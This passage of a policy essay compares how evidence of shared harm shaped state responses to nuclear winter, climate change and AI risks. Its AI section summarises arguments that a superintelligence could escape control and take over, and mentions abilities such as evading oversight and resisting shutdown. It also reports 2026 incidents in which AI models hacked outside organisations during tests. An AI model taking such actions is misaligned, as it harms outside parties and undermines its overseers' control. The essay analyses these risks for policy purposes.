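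Reagan knew about the nuclear winter theory and did not dismiss it, but he used it to argue for missile defence. He said in the same interview that he would continue the research even if the Soviet Union accepted deep cuts in its weapons. He also reasoned in terms of ordinary deterrence, which depends on the balance of weapons, when he said that Soviet leaders didn't have enough of a lead to tempt them into a first strike.

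Missile defence would have given poor protection against a nuclear winter. Sagan reported that optimists expected 5% to 30% of attacking warheads to get through. Even 5% of 18,000 warheads is 900, which is within the range he gave for a climatic catastrophe.

The theory of nuclear winter may have strengthened Reagan's opposition to nuclear war, but it can't have been the source of it. He said publicly in April 1982 that such a war "cannot be won and must never be fought", a year and a half before Sagan and his colleagues announced their results. Lettow (2006), in *President Reagan's Legacy and U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*, treats eliminating the possibility of nuclear war as one of Reagan's own aims.

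The evidence about Mikhail Gorbachev, who became the Soviet leader in March 1985, is more direct. In the Salon interview *Mikhail Gorbachev explains what's rotten in Russia* (2000), he said that Russian and American models had shown a nuclear winter would be extremely destructive to all life on Earth, and that knowing this was "a great stimulus to us" to act.

The science could also have reached Gorbachev through Yevgeny Velikhov, one of the Soviet scientists whom Sagan thanked for checking the results. Velikhov became a technical adviser to Gorbachev.

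This is still rather weak evidence for the claim. Gorbachev gave the interview, which was about the environment, as head of an environmental organisation, roughly 14 years after his main proposals. He also spoke of "all life on Earth", not of damage to the Soviet Union. If we take him at his word, the total harm may have moved him as much as the danger to his own country.

A record from the time suggests that Gorbachev was responding to public opinion rather than to nuclear winter. In February 1987 he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that he wanted to separate the talks on medium-range missiles from the dispute over missile defence. Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, quotes notes of the meeting in which Gorbachev calls this a response to "the state of public opinion around the world". Separating the talks opened the way to the treaty of December 1987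 that banned these missiles.

Wittner credits the peace movement for much of what happened on the American side too. The White House set up a group of officials to campaign against the nuclear freeze movement, and sent them around the country to give speeches from spring 1982 until about spring 1983. Allied governments, facing huge demonstrations, pressed for serious talks. Congress funded only 50 of the 200 MX missiles the administration requested, and wanted progress on arms control in return. Nearly all of this pressure began before anyone had heard of nuclear winter. But the theory gave the movement a new argument, so it may have influenced governments indirectly, through their voters.

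The other explanations are harder to separate. The Soviet economy was struggling, which gave Gorbachev a reason to spend less on the arms race whatever he believed about nuclear winter. He proposed abolishing nuclear weapons by 2000 in January 1986, three months before the Chernobyl accident, so the accident can't have prompted the proposal, though it may have hardened his resolve. He and Reagan also seem to have sincerely disliked nuclear weapons.

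*When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat* (von Hippel, 2026) credits the two leaders and public protest for the cuts and does not mention nuclear winter. Von Hippel, a physicist who met Soviet scientists and advised on arms control, had earlier told the documentary makers Retro Report that the theory increased Gorbachev's concern. The two accounts are compatible if nuclear winter influenced Gorbachev, but only slightly.

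The treaties are another test of whether governments were trying to prevent a nuclear winter. If they were, they should have aimed to get below the threshold, which is why Sagan wanted cuts of more than 90%. The 1991 treaty on strategic weapons allowed each side 6,000 warheads, or 12,000 together, six times the top of his range for the threshold. Even the later New START treaty left each side with about 1,700 deployed, which together was still above that range. Gorbachev and Reagan had both spoken of abolishing nuclear weapons, which would have removed the danger, but they could have wanted that without worrying about nuclear winter.

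### Nuclear autumn and the famine models

By the time the two leaders signed their treaty in 1987, the forecasts had become milder. Scientists using models of the whole globe, including its oceans, found much less cooling than TTAPS had, and journalists began to write about a "nuclear autumn". Starley Thompson, one of these scientists, said nothing in the simulations suggested that human extinction was a real possibility. Michael MacCracken, another, told Retro Report that the effects on farming would still have been huge.

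The largest arms cuts came after these revisions. The two countries' arsenals fell from about 60,000 warheads in 1986 to about 8,000 in 2018, according to von Hippel. If fear of a nuclear winter had been the main reason for the cuts, governments might have lost interest in them as the forecasts became less severe. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, since a severe nuclear autumn is frightening enough and leaders may not have followed the corrections.

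From 2007, researchers including Toon and the climate scientist Alan Robock studied nuclear winter again using modern climate models. They also modelled smaller wars, such as one between India and Pakistan, and other teams used the results to model crops and food supplies. Malhotra and Jaworek cite a 2022 study by Xia and colleagues, which estimated that a regional war could affect more than two billion people and a war between the United States and Russia up to five billion.

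The main dispute is over soot. In 2018 researchers at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, challenged the finding that a war between India and Pakistan could cool the whole world. They disputed earlier estimates of how much there is to burn in the target cities and what kind of soot it would make. Predictions of cooling and crop losses depend on both, so an error in either would affect those predictions too. The National Academies' 2025 report did not settle the dispute. The UN General Assembly has since set up a scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, which is due to report in 2027.

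Governments therefore know much less about nuclear winter than they knew about the ozone layer by 1990. Enough soot high in the atmosphere would certainly cool the ground, but it is uncertain how large a war would be needed to put it there.

### Who would go hungry

A nuclear winter would affect every country, but it would harm some much more than others. Oceans hold their heat, so coasts would cool less than the middle of continents. The Southern Hemisphere would be less cold and dark than the Northern. In 1983 Sagan named Argentina, Australia and South Africa as countries whose farming might survive at first, and Australia also does comparatively well in Xia and colleagues' projections.

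Distance from the war would not protect most countries. An early and crude Soviet simulation put some of the worst cooling in Afghanistan, Iran and Saudi Arabia. People in countries that import much of their food could starve even if their own weather hardly changed, because the main grain exporters are in the north. Japan imported 75% of its food when Sagan was writing. In the recent famine estimates, most of the victims live in countries that no bomb would hit.

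The countries that might suffer little from a nuclear winter have no nuclear weapons, so nobody needs their restraint. In the three-country model, by contrast, the treaty broke up because the country with the least at stake left.

The countries with the most to fear from other countries' wars have acted on that fear to some extent. Norway, Mexico and Austria led a series of conferences on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons, which contributed to a treaty banning them that came into force in 2021. The nuclear-armed states mostly stayed away from the conferences. The states that support the ban gave up little by joining, since they had no nuclear weapons, and many had long wanted disarmament. Even so, the result fits the simple model, because evidence of harm to bystanders mainly influenced the bystanders, which are not the pivotal states.

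### Why the arsenals are not shrinking

New START expired in February 2026. The United States has enough spare warheads and enough room on its missiles to double its deployed force fairly quickly. In 2023 a commission created by Congress recommended preparing to load some or all of these warheads, because China's growing arsenal meant more targets. The United States is also developing a new nuclear cruise missile for its submarines and has revived the plan for a national missile defence.

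One reason states keep nuclear weapons despite this evidence may be that officials doubt the science or have never had to consider it. But a government could accept the science and still keep its weapons, because the evidence concerns what happens if someone fires them, and governments say they own them to prevent that. A government that thinks its arsenal prevents war may even conclude, as Weinberger did, that deterrence matters more if war would be worse. Loss of control of AI differs because building a system might itself cause the harm, without anyone deciding to attack.

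Sagan's best reply was that deterrence can fail by accident. Computers malfunction and leaders misjudge each other, so the world can rule out a nuclear winter only by keeping too few weapons to cause one. He thought a few hundred warheads would be enough to deter an attack. But everyone would share the safety from such a cut, while each government would worry about being weaker than its rivals. So each state has a reason to leave the cuts to others, even if it expects a nuclear winter to harm it too.

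Nuclear winter also added less to the danger facing the United States and Russia than it first appears. Estimates of the immediate deaths in a major war already ran from several hundred million to 1.1 billion, many of them in those two countries. A leader who already considered such a war the worst possible outcome could not rank it any lower. The new information mattered most where a government might otherwise have expected to escape harm, as in a successful surprise attack or a war between other countries.

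A war between India and Pakistan is therefore a better test today. If the recent famine models are right, it could damage American, Russian and Chinese food supplies even if no missiles were aimed at those countries. Malhotra and Jaworek argue that this risk should make preventing nuclear war anywhere a priority for every nuclear-armed state. They found no sign that any of these governments has accounted for the danger in its nuclear planning.

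## Climate change: small shares, expected gains and disputed estimates

Economists have spent decades estimating what climate change will cost each country, so governments know more about their exposure to it than to nuclear winter. But the estimates differ on how much the biggest emitters will lose, and on whether some will lose at all.

### What Americans expected from Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol required rich countries to reduce their combined greenhouse gas emissions to about 5% below the 1990 level by 2008–2012. The American target was a 7% cut. China, India and other developing countries had no targets.

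Sunstein uses work by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer to show how the treaty looked to Americans at the time. The figures are in billions of 1990 dollars.

| | Benefits | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| United States, if all members comply | 12 | 325 |
| United States, if it complies alone | about 0 | 325 |
| World, if all members comply | 96 | 217 |

The world's cost is lower than the American cost because members could trade emission permits, and Russia and Eastern Europe would have made a lot of money by selling theirs.

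Kyoto would have cost Americans more than ten times as much as EPA expected the ozone treaty to cost them, and brought them about 1/300 of the benefit, so it is easy to see why the United States wanted the ozone treaty and not Kyoto. But the treaties differed in three ways: Kyoto would have cost more, its benefit to the whole world was smaller ($96 billion, against roughly $1.1 trillion for ozone), and Americans expected most of the damage from climate change to fall elsewhere. With only two treaties to compare, we can't isolate the effect of any one difference.

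The Kyoto figures show that exposure to climate harm was not needed to explain the American refusal. Americans would have received $12 billion of the $96 billion in benefits, or an eighth. Even if their government had cared about foreigners as much as about Americans and counted the whole $96 billion, the benefits would still have been less than a third of the $325 billion cost.

The benefits were low because Kyoto would have prevented very little of the harm. Nordhaus and Boyer put the worldwide cost of climate change at about $4 trillion, but expected the treaty to reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100. Gases already in the air would keep warming the planet, and emissions from developing countries would keep growing. A government could therefore be very worried about climate change and still think Kyoto a poor use of money.

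All these numbers were contested. Nordhaus and Boyer's estimate of the American cost ranged from $91 billion with worldwide permit trading to $852 billion with none. Even the lower figure is more than seven times the expected American gain. In an early analysis, the Clinton administration estimated that the average family's energy bill would rise by $70 to $110 a year, while an industry-funded study put the cost at $2,700 per household. Sunstein thinks the industry figures were wildly inflated, but they received a lot of publicity.

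In 1997, before the Kyoto meeting, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. The first condition seems to fit an assurance game, in which each player will cooperate if the others do. But the ozone treaty had also given developing countries extra time to comply, and no senator voted against it. The exemption was probably a bigger obstacle for the climate treaty because that treaty was expensive, and because China and India mattered more to the future climate than they had to the ozone layer.

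Some countries that accepted the Kyoto Protocol gave up little. Germany promised an 8% cut when its emissions were already 10% below the 1990 level because East German industry had collapsed. Britain's were already 5% below.

### How economists estimate one country's damage

Economists calculate the domestic cost of carbon in four steps. First, they project each country's population, income and emissions as if climate change did no damage. Next, they use climate models to work out how much an extra tonne of carbon dioxide would warm each country. They then convert that warming into lost income, based on how economies fared in unusually hot or cool years. Finally, they discount the future losses to get a single sum in today's money.

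Estimates published in 2018 cover nearly every country. If the model is right, each range in the table has about a two-in-three chance of containing the true value.

| | Damage per tonne | Range |
|---|---|---|
| India | $86 | $49 to $157 |
| United States | $48 | $1 to $118 |
| Saudi Arabia | $47 | $27 to $86 |
| China | $24 | $4 to $50 |
| Whole world | $417 | $177 to $805 |

Russia, Canada and northern Europe gain from each extra tonne in this version. About 90% of the world's people live in countries that lose.

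The third step largely determines who gains. Burke, Hsiang and Miguel found that economies do best at an average temperature of about 13°C, so warming helps colder countries until they pass that point and harms hotter ones. The average American lived at 13.6°C between 1980 and 2010, according to figures in a review by Kopits, Kraynak and colleagues (2025), *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States*. That is so close to the best temperature that a small change in the estimate determines whether the first degree of warming helps or hurts the United States. This may be why the American range starts so close to zero.

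If every country charged its own emitters for the damage inside its own borders, those charges would cover only about 5% of the global harm. China, for example, produces more than a quarter of the world's carbon dioxide but bears about 6% of the harm. A Chinese carbon price of $24 would therefore cover about 6% of the damage from the country's emissions, or roughly 1.6% of the global harm.

That 5% understates the strength of self-interest, because even a modest carbon price can make many cheap emissions cuts worthwhile. On the 2018 estimates, if some of the largest emitters priced their emissions only at the damage those emissions do to them, their emissions could fall at about the rate needed in models to keep warming between 1.5 and 2°C.

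The list of winners also depends on which version of the estimate is used. The central version counts only the effect of a hot year on growth in that same year. Another version adds the effects in later years and finds that every country loses. Russia, Canada, Germany and France, which gain in the central version, then have some of the largest losses. Russian officials can therefore cite one of these versions whether they want to believe that warming is good for Russia or want to cut emissions.

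Much of the dispute is about how long the damage lasts. The economy soon catches up if a hot year only reduces a country's output, but if it permanently slows growth, the loss compounds and is enormous by 2100. Kopits and colleagues, most of whom are EPA economists writing in their own names, find that recent studies increasingly fall between these extremes. They reran these intermediate studies with the same assumptions about population, emissions and climate, and estimated that American output in 2100 would be 0.4% to 3.4% lower than it would otherwise be. This implies damage to the United States of $10 to $65 for each tonne emitted in 2030.

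Those figures leave out deaths, since a death directly reduces GDP by far less than people would pay to avoid it. When Kopits and colleagues added deaths from changing temperatures and wildfire smoke, the range rose to $46–$99. They still had no figures for many other losses, such as most damage to ecosystems.

### Countries that expect to gain or cope

Russia has the clearest reason to expect a gain. Nordhaus and Boyer estimated that 2.5°C of warming would raise its income by 0.65%, and ProPublica's *The Big Thaw* suggests that no country may be better placed to profit. Vladimir Putin joked in 2002 that Russians could buy fewer fur coats, according to Next Nature's *Climate Craze in Russia* (2010). Russian officials have since presented the country as a potential winner, as the political scientist Debra Javeline observes in DeStazio (2024). The government's January 2020 adaptation plan listed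 advantages to use, including lower heating needs, more farmland and easier Arctic shipping, alongside dangers such as thawing permafrost.

Kyoto gave Russia what amounted to a side payment for joining. Russia's target was to keep its emissions at the 1990 level, but its economy had shrunk so much that by 1997 they were only 70% of that level, and it could sell the difference. In May 2004 the European Union also settled terms for Russia to enter the World Trade Organization, and Putin promised the same day to speed up ratification. Russia ratified the treaty that autumn, and it took effect in 2005.

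In 2010 a two-month heat wave ruined a quarter of Russia's grain crop, and President Dmitry Medvedev blamed global warming. The experience was a little like the West Germans' discovery that their forests were dying. Yet Russia refused to take on a target for the Kyoto Protocol's second period, which began in 2013. One summer may not have been enough to convince officials, especially as most experts then thought it impossible to link a single heat wave to climate change. Russia also earned much of its income from oil and gas, so cutting the world's use of them would have been expensive for Russia even if its government had fully expected to suffer from climate change.

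The rating agency Moody's estimated that warming could raise Canada's GDP by up to 0.3%, or about $9 billion a year, by mid-century. According to the Canadian Institute for Climate Choices' *Will Canada benefit from climate change?*, findings like this have fuelled claims that Canada wastes money by cutting emissions. The institute agrees that Canada will probably fare better than other countries, but thinks this account is incomplete.

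Other rich countries expect to lose something but believe they can cope, much like the players who bought private protection in the 34-nation experiment. The United States, for example, has a varied economy and strong institutions, which make it easier to adapt. It is harder to show that being able to protect themselves leads rich governments to cut emissions less. The Netherlands has some of the best sea defences in the world but has also supported European limits on emissions. This may be because the Dutch know better than most what sea walls cost, and because walls don't protect them from heat or higher prices for imported food.

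### An estimate ten times larger

Bilal and Känzig argue that conventional estimates miss most of the damage. Economists usually compare each country's hot years with its cool years, which leaves out any effect that hits all countries in the same year. Bilal and Känzig instead use the planet's average temperature, which varies naturally with events such as El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific.

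They predict each year's global temperature from the two years before it and treat the error as a shock. Then they track American and European output for ten years after each shock, controlling for recessions, oil prices and interest rates. A shock of 1°C would reduce output per person by more than 10% at its worst in both economies. They fit a model of economic growth to this result, add a climate model, and discount future losses at 2% a year. They estimate the domestic cost of carbon at $226 a tonne for the United States and $216 for the European Union. The same method applied to local temperatures gives $22 and $28.

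To find out how much each economy should cut, they first lower these damage estimates to $182 and $174 a tonne, because the cuts would happen gradually until 2050. They then compare the lower figures with an American estimate of what successive cuts cost.

| Share of the economy worth decarbonising alone | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| If climate change did no damage | 23% | 23% |
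| With damage estimated from local temperature | 30% | 32% |
| With damage estimated from global temperature | 86% | 84% |

The first row is above zero because some clean technology already costs less than what it would replace. The European column is less reliable because Bilal and Känzig used American cost estimates, as they had no comparable European ones.

If Bilal and Känzig are right, neither economy needs a treaty to justify deep cuts. The harm would also be closer to universal than earlier estimates suggested. In a longer study, *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (2024), they find that a warmer planet brings more droughts, storms and extreme heat, which a country's own average temperature barely predicts. These extremes account for about half of the economic effect. Hot and poor countries still seem to suffer more, but the differences between countries are smaller than in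 older studies.

The longer study, as revised in January 2026, puts worldwide damage at $1,207 a tonne, with a wide 95% range of $399 to $2,015. The bottom of that range is a third of the central figure, and if the American figure shrank in the same proportion, it would be about $75. That is within the range that Kopits and colleagues reached by a different method, and slightly below $80, the average cost of avoiding a tonne that Bilal and Känzig cite. Many cuts would still pay for themselves at $75, but they would probably cover far less than 86% of the economy.

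The method is also disputed. The planet has only one average temperature each year, so a world recession that happens to follow a warm year can look like climate damage. Kopits and colleagues left the study out of their comparison for this reason. Bilal and Känzig reply that their result survives when they control for recessions, drop El Niño and volcanic eruptions, or use data going back to 1860. The EDHEC Climate Institute objects that a single global series does not show the differences between economies, such as what they produce and how well they can adapt. That is a serious problem for working out who bears the harm. All the natural shocks were also much smaller than 1°C, so the headline estimates depend on the assumption that large, lasting warming works in the same way as small, mostly temporary warming.

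A sceptic might also ask why nobody noticed such losses. Bilal and Känzig estimate that the world would be more than 20% richer today if it had not warmed between 1960 and 2019. They answer that the damage came in small steps, hidden by ordinary economic fluctuations. That may be true, but it makes the finding much less likely to move a government, because people cannot see the income they would have had in the way West Germans could see their forests dying.

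### Whose damage American officials count

American agencies usually have to compare the costs and benefits of a major rule, so they need a dollar value for the damage done by a tonne of carbon dioxide. Controls on CFCs were worth their cost even if officials counted only the benefits to Americans, but a carbon rule may be worth its cost only if they also count harm to people in other countries.

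The Obama administration counted damage worldwide, and its central estimate was $42 for each tonne emitted in 2020. The first Trump administration counted only damage inside the United States, which cut the estimate to about a seventh. The Biden administration returned to counting worldwide damage, and in 2023 the EPA raised its central estimate to $190 a tonne.

American taxpayers pay for American rules, so their government may reasonably put them first. But if every government puts its own taxpayers first, the governments' carbon prices together cover only the 5% of the harm mentioned above. Americans benefit when other countries count harm to Americans, and the United States can hardly ask for that while refusing to count harm to foreigners.

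In January 2025, on the first day of his second term, Trump disbanded the group of officials who set the figure and told EPA to consider abandoning it. That May, the White House told agencies to put a price on carbon damage only where the law plainly required one. In January 2026, the United States left the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty under which countries set their own targets, for the second time. The following month, EPA withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which was the legal basis for its limits on vehicle emissions.

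The policy changed with each new president, while scientists' knowledge of Americans' exposure changed much less. Officials seem to have chosen whose harm to count according to how much regulation they wanted. Counting only Americans used to reliably produce a small number, but Kopits and colleagues estimate $46 to $99 for the United States alone. That is higher than Obama's figure for the entire world, partly because they give more weight to the future.

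Bilal and Känzig published their first estimates in May 2024, and American policy then moved in the opposite direction. This counts only slightly against the claim that evidence of harm at home changes what governments want, because the estimates were new and disputed, and there is no sign that the officials responsible believed them. Reagan's economists, by contrast, had accepted the estimate of American deaths from ozone loss.

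### Leaders with little to lose and laggards with much

The claim that evidence about who bears a harm changes what states want is hardest to reconcile with which countries have led on climate policy. Finland, Sweden and Norway introduced carbon taxes around 1990, and Canada has at times had a national carbon price, though all four gain from warming in the central version of the 2018 estimates. The United States and India are among the countries expected to lose most, and both have resisted binding cuts.

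Some of this conflict comes from judging old decisions by new estimates. Orszag and Dinan's *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* lists what economists expected from 2.5°C of warming around the time governments were deciding on Kyoto.

| | Expected loss (% of GDP) |
|---|---|
| India | 4.93 |
| European Union | 2.83 |
| United States | 0.45 |
| China | 0.22 |
| Russia | −0.65 (a gain) |

Europe appeared to have six times as much at stake as the United States, relative to the size of its economy. Given these figures, the claim correctly predicts that Europe would support Kyoto and the United States would oppose it. But the figures cover Western Europe as a whole, and Spain may have had far more to fear than Sweden.

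Some leaders also did less than they promised. Canada agreed under Kyoto to cut its emissions by 6%, but by 2003 they had risen by 24%, compared with 13% in the United States. Canada withdrew from Kyoto in 2011 and ended its carbon charge on consumers in 2025. Finland's emissions had risen by 21.5% by 2003, although its target allowed no increase. Sweden and Britain were doing better than their targets required. These countries had until 2012 to meet their targets, but the figures suggest that governments found signing the agreement easier than cutting emissions.

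Sunstein suggests that some leaders signed partly to please their voters, show concern to the world and embarrass the United States. Signing sent these signals at little expense if the target was easy to meet or if nobody would enforce it. Signaling explains treaties better than it explains taxes, because a government that only wanted to look concerned could have chosen something less expensive than the carbon tax Swedish drivers have paid since 1991.

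Values probably matter as well. In 2006 California adopted emissions limits roughly as strict as Kyoto's. Its cuts alone could do almost nothing for its own climate, so its exposure to climate harm can't explain the decision. Californians may have cared about people elsewhere, or hoped that other states would follow.

Domestic interests are the other main explanation. The costs of cutting emissions fall heavily on a few industries, which gives them a strong reason to organise, while the benefits are spread over everyone and mostly come later. American companies fought limits on greenhouse gases, whereas DuPont eventually accepted limits on CFCs. This explanation fits the United States and Russia well, but Norway less well. Norway is a large exporter of oil and gas and has taxed carbon for 35 years, although it burns little of what it sells and gets most of its electricity from dams.

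American policy since 2016 makes it fairly easy to separate the effect of exposure to climate harm from the effect of politics. The United States joined the Paris Agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026. Its coasts and farms were about as vulnerable throughout, so exposure can't explain the reversals, though it may help explain why American support for climate treaties has been weak enough to reverse.

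If each tonne of emissions does India $86 of damage, it should be willing to make many cuts alone. But when Orszag and Dinan were writing, its average income was $820 a year, against $44,970 in the United States, and a poor country has more urgent uses for its money than preventing damage decades away. India had also produced only about 2% of the world's emissions since 1850, while the United States had produced 29%. Despite its exposure, India has wanted the rich countries to cut first and to help pay for its own cuts, much as it did over ozone.

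These comparisons between countries test the claim only indirectly, because the claim is about what happens when a government learns something new. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's prediction that fear for its coasts would make China favour stronger cuts is more relevant. In 2020 China promised to reach net zero carbon emissions before 2060. But by 2020 solar panels had become cheap, Chinese companies made most of them, and coal smoke was polluting Chinese cities. Any of these would have been a good reason to burn less coal, even if officials weren't worried about the coasts.

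### Harm that arrives from abroad

Every estimate of a country's own damage depends on which harms economists count as its own. In *Climate Change and U.S. Interests*, the law professors Freeman and Guzman (2011) reject what they call the "climate change winner" argument, that the United States should do little because it will suffer less than most countries. Their first objection is that relative losses are irrelevant. If a fire will destroy a fifth of your house and half of your neighbour's, you still have good reason to put it out.

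Their second point is that damage elsewhere will also harm Americans. Droughts and floods abroad could shrink the market for American exports, interrupt supplies of oil and food, drive people to migrate, spread disease and start wars that draw in American troops. The models they criticise treat each country in isolation. Nordhaus and Boyer, for example, estimated that 6°C of warming would cost Europe about 17% of its GDP, but did not consider how that loss would affect the American economy.

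Sealing a country off from infectious disease would be very expensive. During the SARS outbreak of 2003, Taiwan quarantined about 150,000 people and took the temperatures of more than 2.7 million travellers. Freeman and Guzman doubt that the United States could keep out infectious diseases without drastic limits on trade and travel. If they are right, countries are less able to escape the harms of climate change than their local temperatures suggest, and a country with mild weather and good sea walls is still exposed to disease from abroad.

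To quantify this, they start from a conventional estimate that climate change would cost the United States 0.5% of GDP and add the following, using midpoints where they give a range.

| Addition | Percentage points of GDP |
|---|---|
| More warming than the models assume | 1 |
| Very bad outcomes cost more than mild ones save | 0.5 |
| Catastrophes | 1.75 |
| Loss of species and other things without a market price | 2.45 |
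| Lost exports | 1.5 |

The total is 7.7%, which they double to 15.4% to allow for lower investment and slower growth. They estimate that stabilising greenhouse gases worldwide would cost about 4% of American GDP. They don't propose that the United States pay the whole cost itself, but on these figures it would gain by doing so.

Freeman and Guzman rightly call the figures highly speculative. The starting estimate appears to come from Nordhaus and Boyer. If so, it already consists almost entirely of catastrophic risk, and the table includes that risk twice. The export figure assumes that climate change permanently removes half as much trade as the financial crisis did in 2008–09, and that each dollar of lost exports makes Americans a dollar poorer. The doubling relies on a result that holds only under certain conditions. Freeman and Guzman also accept that a high enough discount rate would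 defeat the argument.

Lost exports are the only correction that reflects a spillover from abroad, so most of the increase comes from the other corrections. Migration, disease and war, which may be the most important spillovers, are not quantified. The argument is therefore good evidence that the American share is larger than 0.5%, but poor evidence of how much larger.

Orszag and Dinan, then at the Congressional Budget Office, think the main reason to limit emissions is the small chance of a disaster too large to assign to particular countries, such as a rapid rise in sea levels or a huge release of methane from thawing ground. Nordhaus and Boyer had included this danger by asking experts how likely the world was to lose a quarter of its income. They then divided the loss among countries using their estimates of other kinds of damage. The figures in their tables for each country's exposure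 to catastrophe therefore rested largely on the assumption that those other kinds of damage showed how a catastrophic loss would be divided.

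## AI risks seen as reaching every state, including the builder

Governments have even less evidence about their exposure to AI risks than about their exposure to climate change. Climate economists can study past hot years, but there are no past AI catastrophes to study, so officials rely largely on arguments about how the harm would spread.

People most often argue that AI could harm every state, including the one that builds it, through loss of control, biological attacks by small groups using AI, and AI-enabled cyberattacks. A rich state could protect itself far better from some of these than from others.

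### The argument that everyone would die

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the strongest case that losing control of AI would harm everyone. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that every person on Earth, including the builders, will die if anyone anywhere uses methods like today's to build a superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than people at nearly every mental task.

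The argument starts from how engineers make modern AI. They adjust billions of numbers until the system does well in training, rather than writing its behaviour by hand, and they don't know in detail why the result works. Training a system on long, difficult tasks tends to give it something like goals, because a system that keeps finding ways around obstacles succeeds more often. These goals may differ from the ones the engineers intended. Similarly, evolution selected humans for having descendants, but humans ended up with a taste for sugar and invented contraception.

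A superintelligence with its own goals would have uses for energy and raw materials, and no particular reason to leave any for people. People would lose any contest with it because it would be better at planning, persuasion and science. Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers would get only one try at making it safe, since the first real test of their safety methods would be on a system already able to kill them.

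Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligent AI built with current methods would kill everyone. If they are right, no country could escape the harm, whichever one built the system. They want a treaty that bars anyone from keeping more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and they want states to be willing to bomb data centres to enforce it.

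A government that accepted that losing control of superintelligence would harm every state, including its own, might still build it if it thought the disaster unlikely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state gains 100 if it alone builds superintelligence and keeps control of it, and loses 50 if only its rival does. If both build it and keep control, neither gains. If control is lost, each state loses 1,000, and this is equally likely whether one state builds or both do.

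| Chance of losing control | This state's choice | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Hold back | 0 | −69 |
| 2% | Build | 78 | −20 |
| 20% | Hold back | 0 | −240 |
| 20% | Build | −120 | −200 |

If the chance of disaster is 2%, each state does better by building whatever its rival does, so the two are in a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, each does best to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same, which makes it an assurance game. The game changes at about 9%. Both governments know throughout that a loss of control would ruin them equally, so in this example the game they are playing depends on how likely the disaster is.

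### How likely experts think it is

Experts disagree about how likely people are to lose control of AI. According to the first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others gave it a modest chance but worried about its severity. More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser. Views still vary widely, according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards*. The summary lists evading oversight, carrying out long-term plans and resisting shutdown as abilities that could make loss of control possible.

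One objection to Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison of AI training with evolution is that engineers, unlike evolution, can test a system, look inside it and retrain it. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a system can behave well in tests for reasons that stop applying once it is powerful.

Their argument also depends on a fairly sudden jump from systems too weak to do much harm to one that nobody can stop. If AI improves more gradually, people may learn from failures they can survive. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), add that intelligence is not the same as power, and that AI will take decades to spread through the parts of the economy where mistakes are dangerous.

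Relying heavily on slow AI progress would be a mistake, however. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, notes in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that AI models increasingly help develop their successors.

A less severe loss of control might badly harm the builder while leaving most other states unharmed. A system that disabled power grids or banks would probably do the most damage where companies had given it the most access, which could well be the country that built it. A state could partly protect itself by keeping power stations and hospitals off the internet and training staff to work without computers, though this would be expensive.

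### The models that broke out of their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American AI companies, disclosed that models they were using internally had hacked outside organisations. One of OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Center for American Progress, both companies paused training on their new models, then largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards.

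During a training and evaluation exercise in June, another OpenAI model got into non-public parts of a statistics service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). Meta and Google later confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN and *The Indian Express* reported.

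Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents involving its own models. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempts at concealment.

The incidents are good evidence that an AI system can harm outsiders, at home and abroad, without anyone intending it. They are much weaker evidence for the disaster Yudkowsky and Soares describe, because the models were carrying out tasks people had given them, and the companies were able to stop them.

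### Biological attacks by small groups

A small group might use AI to help make a dangerous virus. If the virus spread easily between people, it would reach the country that built the AI, much as Covid-19 reached nearly everywhere. The attackers could live anywhere, because they might use the model over the internet, or download it if its developer had published its *weights*, the numbers that make it work. Anyone who downloads a model can modify it without the developer's knowledge, which makes built-in safeguards hard to maintain.

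A biological attack could harm every state only if it used a contagious germ. A poison, or a germ that does not pass from person to person, would mainly harm the place where the attackers released it. Even against a contagious germ, a state could partly protect itself with vaccines, masks and tighter borders, though Taiwan's efforts against SARS showed how much work that takes.

Much of the evidence on whether AI could help people make biological weapons comes from tests. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues had 153 novices attempt biology tasks in a real laboratory. Help from AI models did not significantly affect whether they completed a core set of tasks. This is reassuring about novices using mid-2025 models, but it is weaker evidence about trained biologists using today's stronger ones. According to the *International AI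 Safety Report 2026*, several companies added safeguards in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons.

The interests of rival governments are unusually close here. Neither Washington nor Beijing gains if a terrorist group uses an AI model to make a virus, whichever country the model came from. But the obvious precaution, publishing fewer model weights, would affect them unequally. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), MacCarthy and Schonander point out that almost all of China's models have published weights, and that China relies on these models to spread its technology at home and abroad. They expect Beijing to see any American pressure to publish fewer weights as a way of holding back Chinese companies.

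### Cyberattacks and the best shield

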